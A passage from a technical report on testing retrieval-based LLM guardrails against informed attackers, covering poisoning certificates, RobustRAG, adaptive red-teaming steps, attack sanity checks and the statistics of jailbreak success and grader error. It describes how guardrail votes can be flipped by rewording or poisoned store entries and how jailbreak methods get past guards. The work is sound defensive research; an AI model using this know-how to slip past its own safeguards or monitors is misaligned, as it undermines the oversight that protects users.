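Small values of k can't give strong certificates. With k = 13, even a unanimous vote tolerates only six changes, and tolerating 1,000 would require k to be at least 2,001. Jia and colleagues also studied votes among all examples within a fixed distance, where hundreds or thousands of neighbours may take part. This gave useful guarantees against 1,000 poisoned images on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A guardrail with 100 stored prompts has too few examples for that, though a dense store might have enough, but only for the kinds of harm it covers well.

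They also showed that an attacker may be able to reverse either of two verdicts with three poisoned examples but not both at once. Certifying inputs together therefore gives a better guarantee for the group. This would help a developer worried about widespread false refusals, but it wouldn't help much against an attacker who needs only one harmful request to get through.

The certificate leaves out several things that matter for guardrails:

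- It applies to plain votes with an exact search. kNNGuard's weighted votes, Class-RAG's classifier and Membrane's guard model all fall outside it.
- It guarantees that a verdict won't change, not that the verdict was right.
- The guarantee is for a particular input. An attacker can reword the request until it has a 3–2 vote, and then a single poisoned entry is enough.
- It takes the number of poisoned entries as given. If anyone can add entries through a report button, two is a very small number.

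Jia and colleagues tested only images, so we don't know how large the gaps would be for real prompts. Better encoders should help defend against poisoning. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photos, switching to features from a pretrained model raised certified accuracy against 500 poisoned images by 43%, because neighbours had the same label more often.

### Certificates for models that read the examples

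A guardrail that gives its examples to a language model needs a different proof. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) develops one for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. The method, RobustRAG, splits the passages into separate groups and asks the model for an answer from each group. It then combines the answers in a way that limits each one's influence. If one of six passages is malicious and each group has two passages, the attacker controls at most one of the three answers.

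The attacker in RobustRAG's proof knows everything about the system and can write anything in the malicious passages. The main case studied has one malicious passage among ten. On the RealtimeQA dataset, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and the proof guarantees a correct answer to 38% of questions under any such attack. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no guarantee for any question. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

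The same idea could work for a guardrail. The classifier would judge the request several times, each time with a different group of examples, and the guardrail would combine the verdicts by vote. But this needs several classifier calls per request, and each call would include fewer examples.

The proof assumes a limit on the number of malicious passages that reach the model, but doesn't show that retrieval will stay within that limit. Xiang and colleagues had web search in mind, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. In an example store with weak access controls, an attacker who can add one well-placed entry can probably add ten.

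PRA-RAG, from July 2026, avoids the repeated calls by combining passages before the language model sees them. It forms every possible subset of n passages from the K retrieved ones and looks for a region of the embedding space that contains more than half of the subsets. The method needs most subsets to be free of poison. With $\varepsilon$ poisoned passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

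For K = 10 and n = 2, there are 45 pairs. With two poisoned passages, 28 pairs are clean, which is more than half. With three, only 21 are clean, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Tan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 71% on one dataset when a fifth of the retrieved passages were poisoned. Their proof limits how far poison can move the combined embedding, but it doesn't guarantee that the final answer stays the same. A small movement near a guardrail's decision boundary could still reverse the verdict. They also rely at one point on poisoned and clean passages being geometrically separable, although they say elsewhere that the method doesn't need strict separation.

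Defences without certificates need less computation but depend on recognising poison. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a defence based only on the surface features of a text relies on features the attacker controls. *GuardRAG* (2026) instead looks for suspicious groups among the retrieved documents. It may miss an attack that uses only a few documents, and it may discard genuine documents that resemble each other. Both problems would be serious for a guardrail, since three poisoned entries can overturn a vote among five retrieved examples, and a developer responding to a new jailbreak may add dozens of nearly identical examples.

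## How should a test against an informed attacker be run?

Certificates cover only a few designs and a few poisoned entries, so developers of most guardrails have to learn about robustness by attacking them. A sound test has seven steps:

1. Write down the claim and the threat model.
2. Freeze the example store and the blocking threshold.
3. Test each component.
4. Attack the whole system, and check that the attacks themselves work.
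5. If the store will change after release, test it while it is changing.
6. Give the design to outside testers.
7. Repair what they break, and retest with new testers.

### Writing the claim first

The developer should write the claim before anyone attacks the guardrail, because it is tempting to redefine success once the results are in. A claim that a tester could disprove might read:

> With the store saved on 1 December and a blocking threshold of 0.5, an informed outsider who sees only verdicts and sends up to 500 queries per goal will achieve at most 5% of the goals on the attached list. The guardrail will block at most 2% of ordinary requests.

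The attached list should state what would count as achieving each goal.

A query limit makes sense for a hosted guardrail, where the service can enforce it, but makes little sense for one that people can download. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 search steps but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence doesn't count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. For a downloadable guardrail, the tester should keep searching until more computation stops improving the attack.

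### Freezing the guardrail

The developer then saves a copy of everything that affects a verdict: the store, the encoder, the similarity measure, k, the thresholds and the decision stage's instructions. If the store kept updating during the main test, the last attack would face a different guardrail from the first. The developer should choose the threshold using examples that aren't in the test, and measure both error rates at that threshold.

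The saved copy needs to be easy to run. Carlini and colleagues recommend a script that runs the whole defence on an input with one command. They report that the researchers who attacked the ICLR 2018 image defences spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than testing them.

The test requests also must not overlap with what is already in the store. In the audit of kNNGuard, Ronchetti removed every moderation prompt that matched a stored prompt exactly or shared its first 200 characters. Many of the passage-based questions can share a passage, so Ronchetti excluded any question whose passage was already in the store.

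A test needs attack methods that weren't used to build the store, as well as new goals. Choi and colleagues kept Membrane's test goals out of its store, but they built the store using all six attack methods in the main test. One of these, the persuasion method PAP, got 22.3% of HarmBench's harmful requests past the guard in that test, and 46.6% when they built a store without PAP. That store also came from fewer harmful prompts (28 instead of 80), so the missing method may not explain the whole difference.

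### Testing the components

Component tests show which parts of the guardrail to attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defences often depend on only one or two parts, and that attacks on those parts can be simpler and stronger than attacks on the whole defence at once.

The tester can check the encoder for collisions and for text it ignores. If the search is approximate, comparing it with an exact search on the same requests shows which misses come from the approximation. To test the decision stage, the tester can use the diagnostic runs with no retrieval, oracle retrieval and misleading retrieval.

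A combined score can hide the failure of one component. On long moderation prompts, kNNGuard's activation branch did little better than chance, yet with the language model Qwen3.5-4B, the combined AUROC fell only from 0.810 on short prompts to 0.755 on long ones. Most of the remaining protection came from the sentence embeddings, so an attacker who knew about their 256-token limit would face much weaker protection.

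Adding a branch can make a guardrail worse. Ronchetti also tested kNNGuard on medium-length checks for unsupported answers, using a store of similar length. The activation branch scored 0.853 alone and 0.837 when combined with the sentence embeddings.

Testers should read the code as well as the description. Membrane's critic discards cells that don't apply to a request, but if it discards all of them, the system passes the two most similar cells to the guard anyway. Testing the critic alone would therefore overstate how much irrelevant or poisoned material it keeps from the guard.

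### Attacking the whole system

An attack should count as a success only if the request passes the guardrail and the protected model's reply achieves the harmful aim. Otherwise a meaningless string could count as a jailbreak. The success rate is then

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{pass})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{pass})$$

If 60% of attacks pass the guardrail and a quarter of those produce the harm, the success rate is 15%. The tester should also report the 60%, because with a model that is more capable or more likely to comply, more of the attacks that pass the same guardrail could produce the harm.

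Membrane's agent tests used a looser definition of attack success, counting any response that wasn't a refusal. The agent also only described what it would do instead of using its tools, so the attack success rates may overstate how many tasks a real agent would have completed.

Someone also has to judge the replies. Choi and colleagues rescored theirs with a model from an unrelated family, and no result for a guarded system changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. This agreement is reassuring, but recognising a refusal is much easier than judging whether harmful instructions would work. Checking successful attacks by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, is more reliable when there are few enough to read.

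The attack also has to pursue the right objective. Tramèr and colleagues describe an image defence that paired a classifier with a separate detector for each class. An attacker only had to fool the detector for the class the classifier chose, but the developers' attack also tried to fool other detectors, which was unnecessary. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the defence to hold, but when they corrected the objective, its accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

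A guardrail tester could make a similar mistake by rewarding an attack for pushing "block" examples out of the retrieved set. Class-RAG always retrieves two unsafe examples, so no attack could remove them all, even if some other wording would get past the classifier. The retrieved examples are useful for diagnosis, but the score should depend on whether the attack achieves its goal.

Testers should use several different kinds of search, including at least one that needs only verdicts. Running two nearly identical searches adds little. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each example instead of the attack that is best on average. For $n$ goals and a set $\mathcal A$ of attacks, where $s_i(a)$ is 1 if attack $a$ achieves goal $i$ and 0 otherwise, this gives

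$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in\mathcal A}s_i(a)$$

If two attacks each achieve 20 of 100 goals, together they achieve between 20 and 40, depending on how many goals they share. Membrane's main results list the six attack methods separately. PAP alone got 53.2% of the harmful agent tasks past the guard, so an attacker who could choose among all six would do at least that well, and probably better.

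Finally, the tester should resend some blocked requests unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues found an image defence so random that it misclassified unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time. A guardrail whose language model samples its output could have the same problem, which would let an attacker get through just by resending a blocked request.

### Checking the attacks

A low attack success rate can mean that the guardrail is strong or that the attack is broken. Carlini and colleagues list several checks for telling these apart in tests on images. Four of them translate well to retrieval:

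| Check | For a guardrail with a retrieval step | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| More budget never lowers success | Allowing more queries or more altered store entries should never reduce the number of goals achieved | The search discards its best attempts, or the guardrail changed during the test |
| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box ones | An attacker who can read the store and the similarities should achieve every goal that a verdict-only attacker achieves | The white-box search is stuck, perhaps where small changes leave the neighbours the same |
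| An attack without limits succeeds | With blocking turned off, nearly every goal should succeed. In a plain vote, replacing all k neighbours with "allow" examples should let every request through | The protected model or another filter is stopping the attack, or the test records verdicts wrongly |
| Random controls fail | Random rewordings and random store entries should rarely succeed | The designed attack adds little to chance, the guardrail is unstable, or the scoring counts harmless replies |

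The simplest way to check the budget is to double the number of attempts. If success rises, the search hasn't finished, and the result applies only to the smaller budget. Tramèr and colleagues used this check to decide when to stop attacking the defence that uses detectors. Doubling the steps from 100 to 200 and starting from ten random points lowered the defence's accuracy by only one more percentage point.

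The white-box check would have exposed the weakness of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the k largest numbers in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A small change to an image can alter which numbers are kept, so the output stays nearly level and then jumps. The developers ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and reported accuracies of 13.1% for an ordinary network and 50.0% for a hardened one. They tried no black-box attack that queried the defended model directly. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random changes to the image, and accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16%.

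A neighbour vote jumps in the same way, so the tester should examine any goal that a verdict-only search achieves but the white-box search does not.

The developers' own tests of the random image defence let attacks change each pixel of a handwritten digit by half the brightness range. Carlini and colleagues note that this is enough to turn any image plain grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The attacks still failed to reduce accuracy to zero, and Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that they were too weak. Thousands of random changes then brought accuracy below 50%.

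Carlini and colleagues ask that random controls succeed less often than white-box attacks, but the controls can sometimes succeed. Some guardrails get worse with any irrelevant text. For example, random entries more than doubled the misses of Sun and Zhang's moderation model. If a poisoning attack had also doubled that model's misses, the tester couldn't have attributed the increase to the poison's wording.

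Two further checks are cheap:

- **Attack a guardrail that ought to fail.** The tester can set k to 1 or delete every stored example of one kind of harm. An attack that can't beat a deliberately weakened guardrail isn't ready for the real one.
- **Investigate odd gaps between similar attacks.** In the tests of another image defence, two attacks that normally differ by a few percentage points succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to a standard step missing from the attack code.

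Passing all of these checks doesn't make a test good. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would satisfy their whole checklist.

### Testing while the store changes

A frozen store can't show how quickly a guardrail learns, or what it gets wrong while learning. Choi and colleagues tested this in Membrane with a test-then-learn protocol:

1. They left one attack method out and built the store from the other five.
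2. They sent a stream of requests that used the missing method, mixed with an equal number of harmless counterparts. HarmBench supplied 320 of each and AgentHarm 176.
3. The guard judged each request before the system could learn from it, and no goal appeared twice.
4. They repeated the stream in 15 random orders for HarmBench and eight for AgentHarm.
5. They compared the last part of each stream with the same starting store when it wasn't allowed to learn.

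On HarmBench, learning reduced the success rate of FlipAttack, which scrambles the letters or word order of a request, from 15.0% to 0.7%. PAP's success rate fell from 46.6% to 27.0%, and PAIR's hardly changed, going from 17.2% to 16.4%. False refusals rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and method.

Judging each request before learning from it is the right rule, because the guardrail then can't get credit for recognising a request it has just stored. But Choi and colleagues generated the attacks beforehand, so the attacker never reacted to what the guardrail had learned. In a stronger test, the attacker would use each verdict to choose the next request while the guardrail kept updating.

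The streams also favored the defender, because every harmful request came with a harmless counterpart that the system could learn from. A real attacker wouldn't supply these counterparts, and Choi and colleagues leave it to future work to create them during live use.

The final success rate also leaves out the harm done earlier in the test. A guardrail could let 60 attacks through, learn from them and finish with an attack success rate of 0%. The tester should report how many attacks succeeded before the guardrail adapted and how long that took, as well as false refusals throughout the stream.

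At regular intervals, the tester should copy the store, then run the earlier attacks and a fixed set of harmless requests on the copy. Repeating the attacks shows whether new entries have undone old protections, and using a copy keeps the test requests out of the live store. If outsiders can influence updates, some of the updates in the test should come from a contributor who is trying to poison the store.

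The stream should also be long enough to fill the store. Membrane's store holds at most 200 cells, and its validator rejects new cells that exceed the limit or nearly duplicate an existing cell. Once the store is full, Membrane's ability to learn about a new attack depends on updating or deleting the right old cells.

### Bringing in outsiders

Developers find it hard to attack their own work well. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defences and sent the results to the developers. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and that team didn't reply. Developers also can't count on others to check their work later. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones.

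The closest example among language model defences is the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with over 500 people. Participants were not told the design of the defences, yet they produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. Testers who know the design should do at least as well, so a developer should give them the saved copy, the store, the code and a description of how the parts work together.

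The developers should also hand over notes on attacks that failed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers usually show only the final, successful attack, which makes it hard to learn how the attackers found it. Notes on failures save testers time and may reveal an attack that the developers abandoned too early. But at least one tester should start without the notes, so the developers' assumptions don't limit everyone's search.

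When an attack succeeds, the developer can replay it with oracle retrieval to help determine whether to repair the search, the store or the decision stage. The quickest repair is often to add the attack to the store, but blocking that same attack is then little evidence that the guardrail will block variants. To test for those, the developer needs new goals and new testers who haven't settled on one approach, and the new testers need to know the repaired design.

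Each retest should measure false refusals, because a repair can raise them, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' retrained pop-up detector. If new testers' results stay within the limits in the written claim, the developer can stop repairing. If the developer later changes the threshold or the encoder, the results no longer apply to the product.

### What developers have tested so far

The published robustness tests of the four main guardrails with a retrieval step fall well short of this procedure:

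| Guardrail | Test | What was adaptive | What the attacker knew | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-RAG | Eight fixed text distortions | Nothing | Nothing about the guardrail | Rewordings designed to change the retrieved examples or the verdict |
| ADRAG | Ten fixed benchmarks | Nothing in the main tests, though training used altered queries and examples | Nothing about the guardrail | Searches against the finished guardrail, and abuse of user reports |
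| kNNGuard | Benchmarks in six domains, including jailbreaks and prompt injections | Nothing in the developers' summary | Nothing in the developers' summary | Searches aimed at the neighbour vote, and store poisoning |
| Membrane | Six attack methods, live streams and store poisoning | The six methods adapted to the protected model, and the poison targeted the store | The protected model's replies; for poisoning, either the feedback process or the cell format | Requests optimised against the guard, and an insider who also has its instructions |

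Chen and colleagues at Meta distorted Class-RAG's test prompts by changing capitalization, adding punctuation, spaces or extra text, joining or splitting words, swapping in similar characters and simulating typos. On prompts from outside the training distribution, Class-RAG's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.920, compared with 0.915 for a similar classifier without retrieval. Those averages include the undistorted prompts, on which both scored 1.

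Class-RAG did worse than the classifier without retrieval when words were joined or split, and its average score fell to 0.901 with a different encoder. Retrieval therefore added little robustness to these distortions. A determined attacker could also do much more than simulate typos.

Guo and colleagues, who developed ADRAG, took misleading examples more seriously. They describe adversarial training as preparing for the worst change within a limit, but they generated the altered examples before training began, so the model never faced an attacker who responded to its current weaknesses. ADRAG's F1 score of 0.916 on WildJailbreak comes from a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't show how ADRAG would handle an attacker who searches for prompts that get past it.

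Abdelfattah and colleagues report an average F1 score of 87.4% for kNNGuard, with false positive and false negative rates that add up to 26.3%. They advise security teams to evaluate guardrails on more than static benchmarks. Ronchetti's later audit found the problem with long prompts but didn't involve an attacker.

Membrane has the most thorough tests of the four. In the main tests, one large language model generated the attacks and a second copy scored the protected model's replies. For each goal, Choi and colleagues kept the attempt with the highest score and gave it to every guardrail. Using the same attacks makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well any guardrail would withstand an attack designed to beat it. If Membrane blocked the chosen attempt, the attack counted as a failure, even if another attempt from the same search would have passed.

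### A minimum version for small developers

Large-scale human testing is expensive, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, and a small developer may not be able to afford this procedure. Some useful tests need little more than a saved copy of the guardrail and a few days of work. Ronchetti, a sole author using two small open models, found kNNGuard's weakness with about 250 to 300 inputs for each range of lengths.

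A reasonable minimum would be:

- **A one-page claim and a saved copy.** The claim names the attacker, the budget and the threshold.
- **Fifty harmful goals and a few hundred harmless requests**, none of them in the store. Some of the harmless requests should closely resemble the harmful ones. Choi and colleagues had people rate a sample of Membrane's harmless HarmBench prompts for how harmful they looked, and the average was only 1.23 out of 5, so easy prompts can make false refusals look rare.
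- **The three diagnostic runs** on the same requests.
- **One automated adaptive search** with up to 200 attempts per goal. The attacking model should receive a description of the guardrail, including the retrieval step.
- **Two controls**, with the guardrail turned off and with random rewordings. The tester should also double the budget for a few goals.
- **One outsider for a day or two**, with full access to the design. Two small companies could test each other's guardrails.

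These numbers are a judgement, not an established standard. The 2025 search against the twelve defences usually levelled off at about two hundred attempts, but newer models may need more.

The search would require at most 10,000 guardrail checks. These would take about eight minutes at kNNGuard's reported 47 milliseconds each. They would take about six and a half hours, run one at a time, with Membrane's faster version, which skips the critic and takes about 2.3 seconds per request. The attacking model and the protected model would probably cost more to run than the guardrail. Reading the successful replies and paying the outsider would also cost money.

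A developer can also avoid some tests by removing the feature that makes them necessary. A small company, for example, can't afford to test a public report button that adds examples without human review. If a person reviews every example before it's added, the company doesn't need to test fully automatic updates, though it still needs to check the review itself.

The minimum version can find serious failures, but it can't justify a broad claim of robustness. A developer who has run only this version should publish the attack budget and the number of goals with the result. If the guardrail protects a model that could do serious damage, a small testing budget is a reason to limit what the model can do or who can use it.

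## How much evidence is enough to call a guardrail robust?

One successful attack disproves the claim that nothing gets past a guardrail, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because the next attack may be better. Failed attacks can support a narrower claim, such as "an informed outsider with 500 queries per goal will achieve at most 5% of goals like these". How well they support it depends on the number of trials, the quality of the attacks and the accuracy of the grading.

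The quality of the attacks can matter far more than their number. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested leading AI models for universal jailbreaks, defined as fixed methods that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 18 were universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 231 of 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer chose from the same techniques.

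The random search succeeded 1.8% of the time (95% confidence interval about 1.1% to 2.8%), while the expert succeeded 46% of the time. The interval is correct for random combinations, but we can't use it to predict how well a skilled person would do.

### What can a run of failures show?

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

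$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If 300 independent attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is at most about 1%. This bound comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of failed attacks when none have succeeded. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attacks.

A bound of 1% gives little assurance against a persistent attacker. If the true chance of success were 0.1% per attempt, a guardrail would withstand 300 independent attempts about 74% of the time, but an attacker who made 1,000 would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

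The same arithmetic works for goals if each trial is a complete search against one goal. To show with 95% confidence that attackers achieve at most 5% of goals, a tester needs 59 goals with no successes, 93 with one success or 124 with two. The fifty goals suggested earlier as a minimum for small developers are slightly too few, since even no successes would leave an upper bound of 5.8%. The tested goals should be a random sample of the kind of goals in the claim, unless the claim covers only a fixed list and the tester attacks every goal on it.

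When some attacks succeed, the Wilson interval is a good choice. For a measured rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval for 0 successful attacks out of 100 is 0 to 3.7%. For 5 out of 100 it is 2.2% to 11.2%, so that result can't show that the true rate is at most 5%. The simpler textbook interval has zero width when there are no successful attacks, which would make 0 out of 10 look as certain as 0 out of 10,000.

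The false refusal rate also needs a confidence interval. If a guardrail blocks 3 of 300 harmless requests, the interval is 0.3% to 2.9%, which doesn't show that the rate is below a claimed limit of 2%. If it blocks 10 of 1,000, the interval is 0.5% to 1.8%, which does. The tester has to show that the limits on false refusals and successful attacks both hold at the same threshold.

Reporting the two rates together also shows which comparisons are possible. Choi and colleagues ran several existing guardrails on prompts produced by the attack PAIR. WildGuard let through 28.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 12.2% of the harmless ones, while LlamaGuard3 let through 41.6% and refused 3.4%. These rates don't show whether WildGuard is the better classifier or just stricter. GuardReasoner let through 21.3% and refused 6.9%, which is better than WildGuard on both measures, so strictness can't explain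 its advantage.

### Why are adaptive attempts not independent?

Formulas that assume independent attempts give the wrong answer for an adaptive attacker, who uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success changes during the search. It may be close to zero for the first hundred attempts and much higher once the attacker has learned what triggers the guardrail. The attacker may also get stuck and send 300 versions of the same bad idea, which is hardly more informative than sending one.

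Timm and colleagues adjust for near-duplicates when they estimate how hard a model is to break. They measure the overlap $\rho_{uv}$ between two attack methods as the number of techniques the methods share, divided by the number that appear in either. If $w_v$ is the weight of method $v$, based on how likely it is to pass their tests, the effective number of distinct methods is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_{u,v} w_u w_v \rho_{uv}}$$

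For ten equally good methods in which every pair overlaps by half, the correction gives 100/55, or about 1.8, so ten successes would count as fewer than two different ways past the guardrail. The correction is applied to successful methods, but failed attempts can overlap too. A tester who reports 300 failures should also say how many different approaches they represent.

Goals also differ in difficulty, so the success rate per attempt doesn't determine the share of goals an attacker will achieve. Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts at each of 100 goals, and 1% of attempts succeed on average. If every goal has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the attacker will achieve about 63 goals. If attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 always fail, the attacker will achieve one.

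Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed this effect in two Llama 2 chat models. Under each of 49 settings, they collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness, because more prompts had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

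The safest unit of analysis is therefore the attacker's goal. The tester runs a full search for each goal and records whether any attempt succeeded. Each search should start fresh, because the results are not independent if an attacker carries strategies from one goal to the next, as Kurakin and colleagues' agents could. To include this kind of learning, a tester can repeat the whole campaign several times and compare the results.

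A report should also plot the share of the attacker's goals achieved at each budget. The curve may flatten because the guardrail is strong or because the search is stuck, and the controls described earlier help tell these apart. The curve should combine results from several configurations of each attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that even the best single configuration of PAIR missed vulnerable prompts that other configurations exposed.

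### How much do grading errors matter?

Large tests usually rely on a language model to decide whether each attack succeeded. Let $t$ be the share of real successes that the grader recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected reported rate is

$$r=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Its true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Equal accuracy therefore isn't enough for a fair comparison, because the grader can make different kinds of error on different systems.

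Someone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for $\alpha$. Timm and colleagues checked their grader against 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. With those error rates, the grader understates high success rates and overstates low ones, so a reported 20% corresponds to a true rate of about 24%, while a reported 3% corresponds to about 1%.

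The 23.6% is uncertain. The first comparison gave 28.5%, and the researchers then relabelled only the 84 replies where the person and the grader disagreed. That corrected some human mistakes but couldn't reveal replies that both had misjudged. The miss rate also varied by subject, from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology.

Error rates measured on one set of replies may not apply to another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its grader missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable replies. If the second rate had held on the benchmark, the grader would have flagged at least 37.9% of replies, even if none had broken the rules, but it flagged only 18.65% of replies to attacks. The benchmark's replies were probably easier to grade than the ones used to check the grader, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals.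 The published error rates can't be used to correct the result, because putting them into the equation gives a negative number of successful attacks.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely a grader is to record a false success. If a grader wrongly counts 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 failed attempts at a goal have about a 90% chance of producing at least one false success. A perfect guardrail would then appear to fail on about nine goals out of ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to study this problem and found that Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations, benefited especially from grading mistakes. The graders it tested did only slightly better than chance on average. But the sample contained only replies that another automated grader had already called harmful, so it left out most of the easy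 refusals.

Multiplying a reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of reported successes that are real, removes false successes from the rate. A reported 60% with a precision of 0.5 becomes 30%. This correction doesn't add back real successes that the grader missed.

Recording a successful attack as a failure is the more dangerous error for anyone claiming robustness. Nasr and colleagues read only the recorded successes, so they could not have found such errors. A developer who wants to show that a guardrail held should also have people read a random sample of the recorded failures, including some from every subject.

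Grading the same result several times can reduce random errors, but the rule for combining the verdicts matters. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that reported success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they turned off the grader's randomness. Requiring ten in a row is so strict that it would make a guardrail look better than it is, because a grader that recognises a real success 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A majority vote would be fairer. Some of the experiments used only ten prompts, so one changed result moved the rate by ten points.

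### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The rates have to estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the tests have to measure those quantities accurately. They argue that comparing unlike quantities is like judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

One study reported a success rate of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, a gradient-based attack. Generation Exploitation could use the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while GCG got a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the extra tries could account for much of the gap.

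Attackers can often succeed by repeating the same request. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries, though with a different grader. Guardrail testers also need this repetition baseline, because a deterministic guardrail always gives the same verdict for the same input, so any gain from repetition comes from the protected model.

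The choice of goals can also distort a comparison. The 160 "harmful" prompts in that earlier comparison included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A guardrail would get a worse score for correctly allowing the harmless ones.

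Even two versions of the same benchmark may not be comparable. Maple and colleagues measured how much more often models gave unsafe answers under attack than without one. The average gap was 7.57 percentage points, down from 19.8 in an earlier version of the benchmark. They warn against treating this as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and grader had all changed. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may have recognised the attacks, but they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the grader may have misread their replies.

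A fair comparison of two guardrails uses the same goals, protected model, attack budget, feedback and grader, and adapts the attacks to each guardrail separately. Comparing the results goal by goal also helps. Suppose attackers achieve 12 goals only against the old guardrail and 2 only against the new one. If the guardrails were equally robust, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

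### A ladder of claims

"Robust" can refer to very different claims, and each needs its own evidence. The table gives the least that would support each one.

| Claim | Least evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Works on known attacks | Fixed attacks that aren't in the store, a comparison without the guardrail, and both error rates at one threshold | Attacks designed after the attacker sees a refusal |
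| Resists outsiders at a stated budget | An adaptive search that sees only what users see, a success curve, and controls showing that the search works | Larger budgets and attackers who know the design |
| Resists informed attackers | Several kinds of adaptive search and outside human testers, all given the design, with the best result counted for each goal | Changes to the store |
| Resists a poisoned store | A stated number of harmful changes, chosen to do the most damage and combined with reworded requests, with both error rates | More changes than the stated number |
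| Certified within limits | A proof that fits the deployed design, and the share of new requests it covers | Every attack outside the proof's limits |

For the second and third claims, a limit of 5% requires testing at least 59 goals if no attack succeeds, and more if some do. These standards are a judgement based on the statistics and on past failures, and no official body has adopted them.

A guardrail can satisfy a later claim without satisfying an earlier one. For example, a certificate for a plain vote can prove that two poisoned entries won't change a verdict, even if an old jailbreak gets past the guardrail without any poisoning. Developers should therefore state every claim they have tested, not just the most impressive one.

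The MLCommons benchmark provides evidence only for the first claim, and it tests models rather than separate guardrails. It uses known types of attack, sent in single messages, and never adapts them. FAR.AI's tests also use fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues treat their standard as a minimum, which a model can meet and still be insecure. Membrane's main tests also provide evidence only for the first claim, but its poisoning tests provide partial evidence for the fourth.

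Evaluators need evidence for the third claim against a full-knowledge attacker before they can call a guardrail robust without qualification. If anyone can change the store after release, they also need evidence for the fourth claim.

### When does a result expire?

A test result applies to a particular guardrail and a particular set of attacks. Several kinds of change should void it, at least in part:

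| Change | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|
| New encoder or similarity measure | Everything that depends on retrieval, including the calculation of any certificate |
| Added, removed or relabelled examples | Fixed tests for requests whose retrieved examples have changed, and all adaptive searches |
| New threshold, k or instructions | Both error rates and the adaptive searches |
| New protected model | Tests of whether attacks achieve their goals, and any search guided by the old model's replies |
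| New attack method | The searches behind any claim about attackers who could use it |
| A leak of the design, or scores newly shown to users | Claims about outsiders who lacked that information |

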